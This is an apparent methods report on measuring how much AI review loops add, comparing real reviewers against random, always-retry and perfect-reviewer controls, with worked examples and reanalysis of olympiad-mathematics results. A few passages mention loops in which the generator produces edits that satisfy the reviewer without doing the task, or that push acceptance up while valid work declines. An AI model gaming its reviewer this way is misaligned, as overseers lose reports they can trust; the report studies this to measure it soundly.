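# Random and perfect-reviewer controls for measuring what AI review adds

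## What a review loop is and why its score can rise

In a review loop, one AI system produces a piece of work, another checks it, and rejected work goes back for another attempt. The work may be an answer to a mathematics problem, a computer program, a formal proof or a financial brief. The model that produces the work is called the generator, and the model or program that accepts or rejects it is called the reviewer (a "verifier" in many papers). Sometimes one model fills both roles.

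Developers add a reviewer to improve on the first answers, and the score often does rise. The rise does not by itself show that the reviewer judges answers well, because a second attempt may succeed whoever asked for it, and a written critique can contain a useful hint even when its verdict is unreliable. To measure what the reviewer's judgement contributes, researchers can run the same loop with substitute reviewers whose judgement is fixed in advance, such as one that accepts and rejects at random and one that looks up the true answer and is never wrong.

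### The spread of AI code review

Most figures on how far AI review has spread come from software, where developers submit bundles of edits, called pull requests, that a colleague traditionally checks before they are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

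The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on fewer pull requests, down from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. These figures come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and didn't cap its developers' spending on it, so the shift is probably smaller elsewhere. In a 2026 report by the trade publication LeadDev, 28% of respondents use AI tools for code review, up from 17% in its 2025 report.

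Merge rates at the company stayed roughly flat, and so did the share of changes that developers later reverted. He et al. claim only that these figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because a merge rate means little once the approval process has changed, and reverts miss many defects. The more important gap for this report is that nobody sent a sample of changes through a reviewer with no judgement. We would expect flat revert rates from a good AI reviewer, but also from a useless one if the company's code was mostly fine to begin with.

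### The loop, step by step

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) uses about the smallest loop possible. The generator answers a mathematics problem. The reviewer receives the problem and the answer, but not the reference solution, and either accepts the answer or rejects it with a written critique. If the reviewer accepts, the first answer is final. If it rejects, the generator receives its own answer and the critique and writes one new answer, which is final even if it is no better. A program then compares the final number with the reference.

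The generator solves each problem only once, and every reviewer checks that same first answer, so two reviewers' scores cannot differ because one got a luckier batch of answers. Tanveer counts an empty or unreadable review as an acceptance, which lowers the measured rejection rate of any reviewer that often produces one.

After a rejection, the generator may repair a wrong answer by replacing it with a right one, or damage a right answer by replacing it with a wrong one. It may also return the same answer or replace one wrong answer with another. Only repairs and damage change the score, so the gain from a round of review is the number of repairs minus the number of damaged answers.

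The new answer can be a revision or a fresh attempt. A revision starts from the earlier answer and usually a critique. A fresh attempt, which *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) calls blind resampling, starts from the original prompt, without the earlier answer or any critique of it. Only a revision carries over whatever was wrong with the first approach.

### One decision, repeated retries, or a choice among several

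Tanveer's loop makes one accept-or-reject decision per problem. Many working systems keep revising until the reviewer accepts or they reach a limit. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which edits another model's prompt, returns each rejection to the editing model as guidance for a new draft. After three failed attempts, it abandons the edit and restores the last version that worked. The editing model keeps the whole conversation during these retries, including the specific objections to its earlier drafts. This is deliberate, but it can also lead the loop to produce an edit that satisfies the reviewer without accomplishing the task.

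Each extra round gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a reviewer that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances once the generator adapts to its verdicts. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence in which the reviewer rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the reviewer accepts the broken version. They show that the acceptance rate can keep rising while the share of valid plans falls. In their equations, this happens only if the reviewer's error rates drift over the rounds or the reviewer does worse than chance. Such drift is plausible when every revision responds to the reviewer's own complaints.

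In the remaining form of review, nothing goes back to the generator. It writes several answers, and a selection rule chooses one to submit. The rule may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code on chosen inputs), a majority vote, or a language model that scores each candidate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this ranking of candidates from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own against a standard of correctness. Answers are never revised, so they cannot be made worse, but the rule can still choose a wrong answer over a right one.

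### Counting a reviewer's errors

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and a reviewer then gives these invented verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The reviewer accepted 10 of the 40 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 25%. It sent back 6 of the 60 right answers, a false rejection rate of 10%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer caught, here 30 of 40, or 75%.

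Recall alone is a generous measure, because a reviewer that rejects everything scores 100%. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI code-review agents find bugs that humans had confirmed in real projects. The best agent found 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its top five comments, up from 47.7% for the best model five months before, and agents did markedly worse on company-internal code. Every task in the benchmark contains a bug, so the scores don't measure how often the same agents would flag sound code.

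Targeting is the share of wrong answers a reviewer rejects minus the share of right answers it rejects, so it reflects both kinds of error. Here it is 75% minus 10%, or 65 percentage points. A reviewer that ignores the answer has a targeting of zero, no matter how often it rejects.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 54 of 64, or 84%. (Some authors instead use the word for the share of rejected answers that are wrong, here 30 of 36, or 83%.) The precision of acceptances depends on the generator as well as the reviewer. If the generator is right on only 20 questions in 100, the same reviewer, with the same error rates, will accept 18 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its precision will drop to 47%.

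Precision also limits what retries can achieve. If the loop discards each rejected answer and makes a fresh attempt until the reviewer accepts one, it outputs only accepted answers. When all questions are equally hard, the final score settles at 84% for the stronger generator and 47% for the weaker, no matter how many attempts the budget allows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general version of this limit. False rejections do less harm in such a loop because, as Stroebl and colleagues observe, the generator can produce more answers until a right one is accepted.

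The last measure, pass@k (also known as coverage), is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, so it doesn't depend on the reviewer's errors. It rises more slowly with k than it would if every problem were equally hard. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. If the solve rate were 27% on every problem, ten attempts would bring pass@k to 96%. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems and more attempts at those rarely help.

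With far more samples, coverage reaches 98%, but a majority vote over the same model's answers stays near 43%. The gap is the score lost by not knowing which answer to submit. Only a perfect reviewer can turn pass@k into a final score, and reporting "success within k attempts" implicitly assumes such a reviewer. Verma, for example, counts a programming task as solved if any of the first k attempts passes the same tests used for scoring.

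### Why a comparison with no review cannot separate the causes

The table can be read as a pupil's homework. The pupil does 100 sums and gets 60 right. A parent looks them over and hands back 36, some with a remark in the margin, and the pupil redoes those. The teacher later finds 75 right. Without the parent, the pupil would have had 60 right, so the parent seems to have added 15 correct answers.

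The parent's review could have produced the 15-sum gain in three ways. The parent may have used good judgement and picked out mostly wrong sums. The pupil may have been careless the first time and would have done better on a second attempt at any 36 sums. Or the remarks may have helped, since "you forgot to carry the one" can teach a method that the pupil then applies correctly, even if the parent had little idea which sums were wrong. Judgement, a second attempt and remarks are all present on an evening with the parent and absent on an evening without, so the difference of 15 sums combines their effects, and measuring it more carefully won't separate them.

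The causes also depend on one another. If the pupil's second attempt is no better than the first, and right and wrong sums are equally likely to be sent back, corrections and new mistakes cancel out on average and the score doesn't rise. The extra attempt helps when it is better than the first, or when someone sends back wrong sums more often than right ones.

Verma makes the same complaint about programs that repair their own code. Researchers typically compare such a loop with a single attempt, so they credit the feedback with any gain from the extra attempts. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) guards against a related mistake with a best-of-three baseline, which writes three patches, tests each and keeps the best. This baseline shows how much gain comes from extra attempts rather than from the controlling program.

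Each of the controls in the following sections changes one thing about the parent or the pupil:

- A random reviewer hands back sums by lot, without looking at them, and it is rate-matched if it hands back 36, as the parent did.
- An always-retry arm hands back all 100.
- A perfect reviewer has the answer key and hands back exactly the 40 wrong sums.
- A fresh-attempt control gives the pupil a clean sheet with the question on it, without the old working or any remark.
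- Placebo feedback puts a remark of the usual kind beside each returned sum, but one with no true information about the mistake.

The perfect reviewer does not bring the score to 100, because the pupil will get some of those 40 sums wrong again. Its score is the highest that better judgement could achieve with this pupil, this kind of remark and one more attempt.

A random reviewer picks sums by lottery and cannot write remarks, so the experimenter has to decide what text, if any, to send back with each sum it picks. If the parent's rejections come with real remarks and the lottery's come with none, the gap between the two scores reflects both the parent's choice of sums and the parent's remarks. Sending the same bare "try again" with every rejection isolates the choice of sums, but it also removes the parent's remarks, which may have been the most useful part of the review.

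## What each control isolates, worked in numbers

Five rates determine the expected score of every arm in a loop with a single revision, such as Tanveer's:

- p, the generator's accuracy on its first answers
- t, the chance that the reviewer accepts a right answer
- f, the chance that it accepts a wrong one
- R, the chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer
- D, the chance that a revision damages a right one

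Targeting, as defined earlier, is t − f. The rejection rate r also follows from these, because the reviewer rejects a share 1 − t of the right answers and a share 1 − f of the wrong ones:

r = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

This example uses the invented values p = 0.6, t = 0.9, f = 0.3, R = 0.3 and D = 0.1. Out of 100 first answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The reviewer sends back 6 of the right answers and 28 of the wrong ones, so r is 34%.

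### One revision

A rate-matched random reviewer also sends back 34 answers in 100, but it takes the same share of the right answers as of the wrong ones. Its expected score is

p + r[(1 − p)R − pD]

In the example, the random reviewer sends back 13.6 wrong answers, of which 4.1 are corrected, and 20.4 right answers, of which 2.0 become wrong. This raises the score from 60.0% to 62.0%, even though the reviewer uses no judgement in choosing which answers to send back.

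The real reviewer's score is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)R − p(1 − t)D

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) derive the same expression in *The Calibration Floor* for a model that revises its own answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Here, revision repairs 8.4 of the 28 wrong answers and damages 0.6 of the 6 right ones, for a score of 67.8%.

To get the difference between the two, compare how often each reviewer rejects. The real one rejects wrong answers at the rate 1 − f, which is higher than r by p(t − f). It rejects right answers at the rate 1 − t, which is lower than r by (1 − p)(t − f). The first gap brings extra repairs and the second avoids damage. Adding them gives

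real − random = p(1 − p)(t − f)(R + D)

or 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.4, which is 5.8 points.

Any factor in that product can make the difference zero. If the generator is always right or always wrong, p(1 − p) is zero because there are no right and wrong answers to tell apart. If the reviewer accepts right and wrong answers equally often, t − f is zero. If the generator returns the same answer whatever the reviewer writes, R + D is zero, and even an excellent reviewer will score the same as the random control. A null result against a random control is therefore ambiguous unless the study also reports R and D.

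The always-retry arm is the random formula with r = 1. The perfect reviewer sends back only wrong answers, so it causes no damage and scores p + (1 − p)R. For 100 questions:

| | Wrong answers sent back | Right answers sent back | Repairs | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Rate-matched random | 13.6 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 62.0% |
| Always-retry | 40 | 60 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 66.0% |
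| Real reviewer | 28 | 6 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 67.8% |
| Perfect reviewer | 40 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 72.0% |

Of the 7.8 points that the real reviewer gains over no review, 2.0 come from the extra revisions and 5.8 from targeting. Its lead over always-retry is only 1.8 points, which equals ptD − (1 − p)fR. Accepting 54 right answers protects 5.4 of them from damage, but accepting 12 wrong ones gives up 3.6 repairs. If revisions never damaged right answers, always-retry would match the perfect reviewer, and a real reviewer that accepted any wrong answers would score lower. So a reviewer can be good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which the random control measures, and still be hardly worth installing. Comparing it with always-retry is a better guide to whether a developer should install it.

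The random reviewer gained 2.0 points only because p was fairly low. Indiscriminate revision helps when (1 − p)R is greater than pD, or equivalently when p is below R/(R + D), which is 75% here. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) gives the same break-even rule as a minimum error rate above which repair helps. Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that to break even, the repair rate must be 3 times the damage rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this rising requirement matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

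Above the break-even point, revision does harm on average, so comparing the reviewer with no review understates what its judgement adds. If p rises to 0.9 in the example and the other rates stay the same, no review scores 90.0%, the rate-matched random reviewer 89.0%, always-retry 84.0% and the real reviewer 91.2%. The real reviewer gains only 1.2 points over no review, but its targeting contributes 2.2, because revising at random at the same rate loses 1.0 point.

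Reitich's measurements include a case this lopsided. A small language model, Llama 3.2, solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved each again while shown a worked solution from another small model, Mistral. The second pass repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers and damaged 114 of 419 right ones, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and damaged 10 of 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Every problem got a second pass, so 67.4% and 85.2% are always-retry scores. The perfect reviewer's score can be calculated from the same counts without another experiment. If only Llama 3.2's wrong answers had been retried, it would have kept its 419 right answers and added 32, for 90.2%, about 6 points more than it scored alone.

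### The share of the available gain

The difference between the random and perfect scores is the most that better decisions could add over random ones. In the first example it is 72.0 minus 62.0, or 10.0 points, and the reviewer gained 5.8 of them, or 58%.

The real reviewer's score is 58% of the way from the random score to the perfect one. A reviewer would have the same expected score if it used the answer key on a random 58% of questions and decided the rest at random, at the original 34% rate.

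The perfect reviewer's score is an upper bound only when R and D are the same for both reviewers. Suppose the real reviewer makes the same imperfect decisions but writes better critiques, which raise R from 0.3 to 0.5. Its 28 correct rejections then yield 14 repairs instead of 8.4, and its score becomes 73.4%, above the perfect reviewer's 72.0%. With the same critiques, the perfect reviewer would score 80.0%. An experimenter who pairs perfect decisions with a bare "wrong, try again" and the real reviewer's decisions with detailed comments may well find a share above 100%.

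In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured how much R depends on what the generator learns about its mistake. They took step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, with the first wrong step marked, mostly by human annotators. The model then wrote a different version of the marked step and continued from there. They also ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen step, to check whether any rewriting would have helped as much.

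| | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Damaged, true location | Damaged, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

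The repair rate was 1.7 to 3.5 times as high with the true location as with a random one. Revision with a random location still repaired between 5% and 22% of wrong answers, and if the baseline had been no revision, all of those repairs would have been credited to finding the mistake. At these rates, a generator that tracks shuffled objects with 50% accuracy would reach 68.6% with the true location and 56.9% with a random one.

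Part of the random arm's lower repair rate may come from fewer retries, because the random draw could also land on "no mistake", which left the solution unchanged. Also, four of the five damage rates are based on only 45 right answers each, so 6.7% is three answers. I don't think either problem could explain a doubling of repairs across all five tasks, but the damage columns deserve little weight.

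In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen and colleagues also simulated reviewers between the random and perfect controls, which gave the true error location a fixed percentage of the time and a wrong one otherwise. For most tasks, the repair rate exceeded the damage rate once the location was right about 60–70% of the time. The break-even rule implies that this threshold would be higher for a generator that is usually right.

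A flag is sometimes useless without further information. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates detecting a false claim from repairing it, and gives the generator a reference value along with the flag. Without the reference, the model can only try again, and its chance of getting the claim right is near zero for an obscure compound it never learned. Detection can then improve without improving accuracy, because the larger t − f is multiplied by an R close to zero.

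### Fresh attempts with the last answer kept

Now suppose each rejection leads to a fresh attempt, up to k attempts in total. The loop submits the first answer the reviewer accepts, or the last answer if the reviewer accepts none.

A random reviewer scores exactly p in this loop, however many retries it requests. It decides when to stop without regard to correctness, so the answer it stops on is right with probability p. The always-retry arm, which always submits attempt k, also scores p, but generates k answers instead of one. Retries therefore help only if something detects right answers, or if later attempts are better than the first, for instance because the generator gets more time or a better prompt.

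For a real reviewer, write P for its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right:

P = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

If the reviewer accepts one of the first k − 1 attempts, the submitted answer is right with chance P. If it rejects all of them, which happens with chance r^(k − 1), the loop submits a last attempt that is right with chance p. So the score is

P − (P − p) × r^(k − 1)

Suppose half of all attempts are right (p = 0.5), and the reviewer accepts 90% of right attempts (t = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4). It then rejects 35% of attempts, and its precision is 0.45/0.65, or 69.2%. The perfect reviewer finds a right answer unless all k attempts fail, so it scores 1 − 0.5^k, which is pass@k.

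| Attempts allowed | Random | Real | Perfect | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |
| 2 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 68.4% | 93.8% | 42% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 69.2% | 99.6% | 39% |
| No limit | 50.0% | 69.2% | 100% | 38% |

The same reviewer captures 50% of the available gain when two attempts are allowed, but 39% when eight are allowed. With a perfect reviewer, the score rises with each additional attempt allowed. The real reviewer has usually stopped before the later attempts, often on a wrong answer, and fewer than one question in a thousand reaches the eighth. Shares measured under different attempt limits therefore shouldn't be compared.

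As k grows, r^(k − 1) goes to zero and the score tends to the reviewer's precision. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this limit for a single question. It also proves that the precision equals p when verdicts are independent of correctness and 1 when the reviewer is perfect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls precision minus accuracy the "verifier gain". The average number of attempts until acceptance is one divided by the acceptance rate, so this reviewer needs about 1.5 attempts and a perfect one needs 2. *ROC-n-reroll* also shows that the score at small budgets is a poor guide to the score at large ones. Two reviewers can have the same score when they are lenient and different scores once they are strict enough to reject most answers.

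The rule for what happens when every attempt fails review must be the same in all arms. Iyengar analyses a loop that then submits nothing and counts the question as failed. Under that rule, the real reviewer in the example scores 60.8% after two attempts instead of 62.5%, and a rate-matched random reviewer scores 43.9%, below the generator's own accuracy. If the real reviewer's loop keeps its last answer and the random control's loop gives up, several percentage points of the reviewer's measured advantage will come from the fallback rule.

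The revision formulas also apply to fresh attempts. A fresh attempt turns a wrong answer right with chance p and a right answer wrong with chance 1 − p, so R = p and D = 1 − p. The bracketed term in the random reviewer's score, (1 − p)R − pD, is then zero. The real reviewer's lead becomes p(1 − p)(t − f), or 12.5 points here, which is the gain in the two-attempt row.

### Matching the rejection rate

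If a random control rejects at an arbitrary rate, such as half the time, comparing a reviewer with it mixes the effect of the reviewer's judgement with the effect of more or fewer revisions. In the first worked example, a control that rejects half the time would score 63.0% and one that rejects everything would score 66.0%, so the baseline depends on the rate chosen.

The random control's rejection rate also has to change with every setting of the reviewer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) asks a model for nine verdicts on an answer and compares three rules, which send the answer back if any, a majority or all nine of the verdicts are "incorrect". In its experiments, the models recognised right answers so poorly that repeated correction broke more answers than it fixed. The "any" rule always rejects at least as often as the "all nine" rule, so a ranking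 of the three rules partly reflects how much revision each one triggers. Each rule would need its own random control to show whether its verdicts were better than random ones.

The simplest way to match the reviewer's rejection rate, r, is to reject each answer with probability r. On 100 answers with r at 34%, the number of rejections will vary by about 5 either way. Randomly shuffling the reviewer's actual verdicts among the tasks avoids that variation, because it always rejects exactly 34 answers. Repeating the shuffle many times gives an average score and its spread, as in a permutation test.

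Neither method is always necessary. Chen and colleagues put every answer through up to two rounds of revision, store each version, and then compute the scores for never revising, always revising, and revising only when confidence is below a given threshold. With such a record, the random control is a weighted average of the never-revise and always-revise scores and needs no extra model calls. *Precision on Demand* (2026) computes a rate-matched control this way for a small model that switches to more exact weights at uncertain steps. The calculation has no sampling error, but it describes a replay of stored outputs, and the planned live random control never ran. Replay is reliable when the reviewer only decides which of two stored answers to keep, but not when the reviewer's critique shapes the revision or one revision leads to another.

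Matching a random reviewer to the overall rejection rate doesn't control for question difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% right first answers, and half are hard, with 30%. A reviewer that reads only the questions rejects 10% of answers to easy ones and 70% of answers to hard ones. Overall, it rejects 62.5% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, an apparent targeting of 37.5 points. With R = 0.3 and D = 0.1 on every question, it scores 66.0%, against 62.4% for a random reviewer with the same overall rate. If the experimenter instead creates the control by shuffling the reviewer's verdicts separately within the easy half and the hard half, the control also averages 66.0% and the advantage disappears.

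The right control depends on the claim. Those 3.6 points are a real benefit to someone who only wants to use retries where they help, but they aren't evidence that the reviewer can check an answer. Most reviewers probably do some of each, recognizing hard tasks and checking answers. On a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar finds that one verifier's average score for a task correlates at 0.59 with how often the generator solves that task. The verifier scores a correct patch above an incorrect one 79% of the time when patches from all tasks are pooled, and 75% of the time when both patches come from the same task. Chance would give 50%, so about a seventh of the verifier's apparent skill (4 of 29 points) comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

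*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), a training study, includes a stricter version of the shuffle that could be applied to reviewers' verdicts. Its default control assigns a teacher model's choices to the wrong prompts. The stricter control preserves how often the teacher reversed an earlier model's choice within each difficulty band, and it must differ from the teacher on half the items. This second condition limits a problem with ordinary shuffles, which leave many answers with the same verdict by chance. But it also makes the verdicts not quite random, so the formula for the random reviewer's score may not hold.

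### Matching the critique and the budget

The message sent with a random rejection can change the result more than the rejection rate does. Suppose that in the one-revision example the real critiques give R = 0.3, while a bare "try again" gives R = 0.15 and the same damage. A random reviewer that sends the bare message scores 60.0%, because its repairs and damage cancel. The real reviewer beats it by 7.8 points, of which 5.8 come from targeting and 2.0 from the critiques.

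The cleanest remedy is to have the reviewer write a critique of every answer, including those it accepts, and to send that critique whenever the random control picks the answer. Both arms then use the same critiques and differ only in which answers go back. However, a reviewer that has to criticize an answer it has judged correct may invent an objection, which may raise D in the random arm. Sending a bare message in both arms avoids that problem but loses the critiques, so both versions are worth running.

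The comparison also has to account for compute. The one-revision loop uses 100 first answers, 100 reviews and 34 revisions. If a review takes as much compute as an answer, as Iyengar assumes for language-model judges, the loop uses 234 calls per 100 questions, while always-retry uses 200. If the control uses the other 34 calls to revise about a third of its answers a second time, and R and D stay the same, its score rises from 66.0% to about 67.2%, and the reviewer's lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.6. Calls are only a rough measure of compute, because a reviewer that reasons at length before each verdict can use many more tokens than the generator did.

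With more rounds, the comparison starts to favour the reviewer. Wu and colleagues show that a loop that always revises approaches a score of R/(R + D), here 75%, but only after revising every answer many times. If the real reviewer checks each new version and stops when it accepts one, the same five rates give a score of 76.0% with an average of 0.65 revisions per question. The final scores are almost equal, so at that point the reviewer helps mainly by reducing the number of revisions.

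When each retry is a fresh attempt and the last answer is kept, a random reviewer scores p whatever its budget. A fair comparison in that case is a method that can use additional answers, such as a majority vote. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) recommends comparing any uncertainty signal with resampling and voting at the same budget, and reporting how often the signal triggers a replacement.

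The same paper gives a reason why many such comparisons find no effect. A reviewer can improve the score only on questions that the generator got wrong, so the number of initial errors limits the effect an experiment can detect. If the generator answers 95% of 200 questions correctly, ten answers are wrong, and with R = 0.3 even the perfect reviewer will repair only about three. For a difference to be significant in a standard two-sided sign test at the 5% level, at least six answers must change, all in the same direction. The experiment would therefore most likely show no significant effect, even with the perfect reviewer.

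### What happens when the rates are not constant

The formulas use the same R and D for the answers a reviewer catches and those it misses. But real reviewers may catch the obvious errors, which are probably easier to fix. Suppose the repair rate is 0.4 for the 28 wrong answers the reviewer rejects and about 0.07 for the 12 it accepts, which keeps the average at 0.3. The random, always-retry and perfect scores don't change, but the real reviewer's score rises from 67.8% to 70.6%. Its lead over random is then 8.6 points, not the 5.8 given by the formula. The experiment still measures the value of the reviewer's choices correctly, but multiplying a published targeting figure by an average repair rate gives the wrong answer.

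Uneven difficulty does more harm to the predictions for repeated attempts. In the fresh-attempt example p was 0.5 on every question. Suppose instead that the generator solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The random reviewer still scores 50%, but the scores after eight attempts change a great deal:

| | p = 0.5 on every question | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 |
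|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Real | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| Perfect | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Share of the available gain | 39% | 27% |

The reviewer's error rates are the same in both columns, and so is its precision over all first answers, 69.2%. The loop no longer approaches that figure because precision is 95% on the easy half of the questions and 20% on the hard half. On a hard question, the loop keeps producing wrong answers until the reviewer accepts one. The loop's accuracy approaches the average of the per-question precisions, which is why Dorner and colleagues state their result for one question at a time. Reitich similarly points out that predictions based on repair and damage rates pooled over a whole test set can be wrong when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes.

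The false acceptance rate, f, also varies with the generator and the difficulty of the task. Stroebl and colleagues find that weaker generators write more programs that pass a benchmark's ordinary tests but fail its more thorough ones, so a value of f measured with one generator may not hold for another. Harder tasks need more attempts and also produce more false acceptances. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts rechecked accepted answers and found a larger share of false acceptances among problems that had needed more attempts. When a false acceptance carries a penalty, Stroebl and colleagues find that the best number of attempts is often five or fewer, even if computing is free.

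Independence matters for repeated reviews as well as for repeated attempts. One way to lower f is to ask the reviewer three times and accept an answer only if all three verdicts approve it. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.4, independent verdicts would cut f to 0.06 and t to 0.73, raising the precision at p = 0.5 from 69% to 92%. Suppose instead that a third of the wrong answers fool the reviewer every time and the rest fool it 10% of the time. A single verdict still has f = 0.4, but requiring three approvals only lowers f to 0.33. If t again falls to 0.73, the precision stays at 69%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that when acceptance rates vary between answers, false acceptances need not shrink geometrically with each added check. Language-model judges seem close to this pessimistic case. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers fool at least six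 out of eight judges.

Scoring can also misclassify repair and damage. Most evaluations use a program to extract the final answer from the generator's text and mark an unreadable answer wrong. If a correct first answer ran out of space and the revision states it clearly, the revision is counted as a repair. Chen and colleagues separated these format effects from real changes of answer in self-revision by models of various sizes. Where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effects were larger than the effects of changed content. Running the same model and task under two prompts, one of which often cut answers short, was enough to turn an apparent harm from revision into an apparent gain.

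A random control only partly protects against this. It goes through the same extraction, so an inflated R raises its score along with the real reviewer's. But a reviewer that rejects every unreadable answer has high targeting by the formula and will clearly beat the random control, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one when both are readable.

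## Reviewers of olympiad answers, with the missing controls reconstructed

Tanveer used the one-revision loop described earlier to test how much a reviewer's own ability matters. The generator, Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote one answer to each of 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, and got 52 right. Three reviewers each checked all 100 answers: a second copy of the generator (self-review), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b (the cross-family reviewer), and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (the weak reviewer), which solves almost none of these problems on its own.

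Tanveer kept only problems whose answer is a plain number, so that a program could grade them by exact match. This favours number theory and combinatorics, but it avoids a serious problem with Omni-MATH, which is that automatic scorers can disagree about which answers are correct. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026), two scorers agreed on only 70% of the Omni-MATH outputs they both scored, and they put the same model's accuracy at 16.7% and 35.6%.

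| | Self-review | Cross-family | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – replaced by another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – returned unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – returned unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Tanveer compared the arms with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the problems on which two arms differ. The cross-family reviewer arm solved 12 problems that the no-review arm missed, and missed none that it solved (p = 0.0005). Self-review gained 9 problems and lost 3 (p = 0.146), which could easily be luck. The weak reviewer changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used. The weak reviewer's result depends on the prompt, because the same model returned mostly empty text under an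 earlier, longer prompt.

The six-point gap between the two better reviewers isn't significant either (p = 0.238). With 100 problems, that gap and p-value imply that the cross-family arm was right on 12 problems that self-review got wrong, and wrong on six that self-review got right. On three of the 12, the original answer was right and self-review made it wrong. It follows that the cross-family arm alone repaired nine problems, self-review alone repaired six, and both repaired only three. If the two sets of repairs were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about two, so there is little sign that both reviewers were fixing the same easy mistakes.

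### Was the difference in targeting or in repair?

Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability affects which answers it rejects far more clearly than it affects how well the generator repairs them. The main evidence is that self-review rejected 35% of right answers, while the cross-family reviewer rejected 2%. Self-review had the higher false rejection rate on 17 problems, and the cross-family reviewer had the higher rate on none (p = 0.000015).

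But self-review also caught many more of the wrong answers, 85% against 56%. Its targeting is therefore 51 points, against 54 for the cross-family reviewer. By this measure the two are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the cross-family reviewer is more lenient. Some of that leniency comes from the setup, because the provider's rate limit cut off 16% of the cross-family reviewer's reviews. Those counted as acceptances, which may have lowered both of its rejection rates.

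The repair rates differ more. The generator repaired 9 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review sent back (22%) and 12 of the 27 that the cross-family reviewer sent back (44%). Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.06. Tanveer reports a significant difference, 15% against 43% (p = 0.0074), but those are shares of all rejections, including rejections of right answers, which leave nothing to repair.

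Tanveer also writes that miscorrection "given an attempted change" is almost identical for the two reviewers, at 39% and 43%, but those figures are again shares of all rejections. Among wrong answers that the generator actually changed, 23 of 32 (72%) stayed wrong after self-review and 12 of 24 (50%) after cross-family review. The counts therefore fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, that the two reviewers are similar in targeting and really differ in repair, though a hundred problems are too few to settle it.

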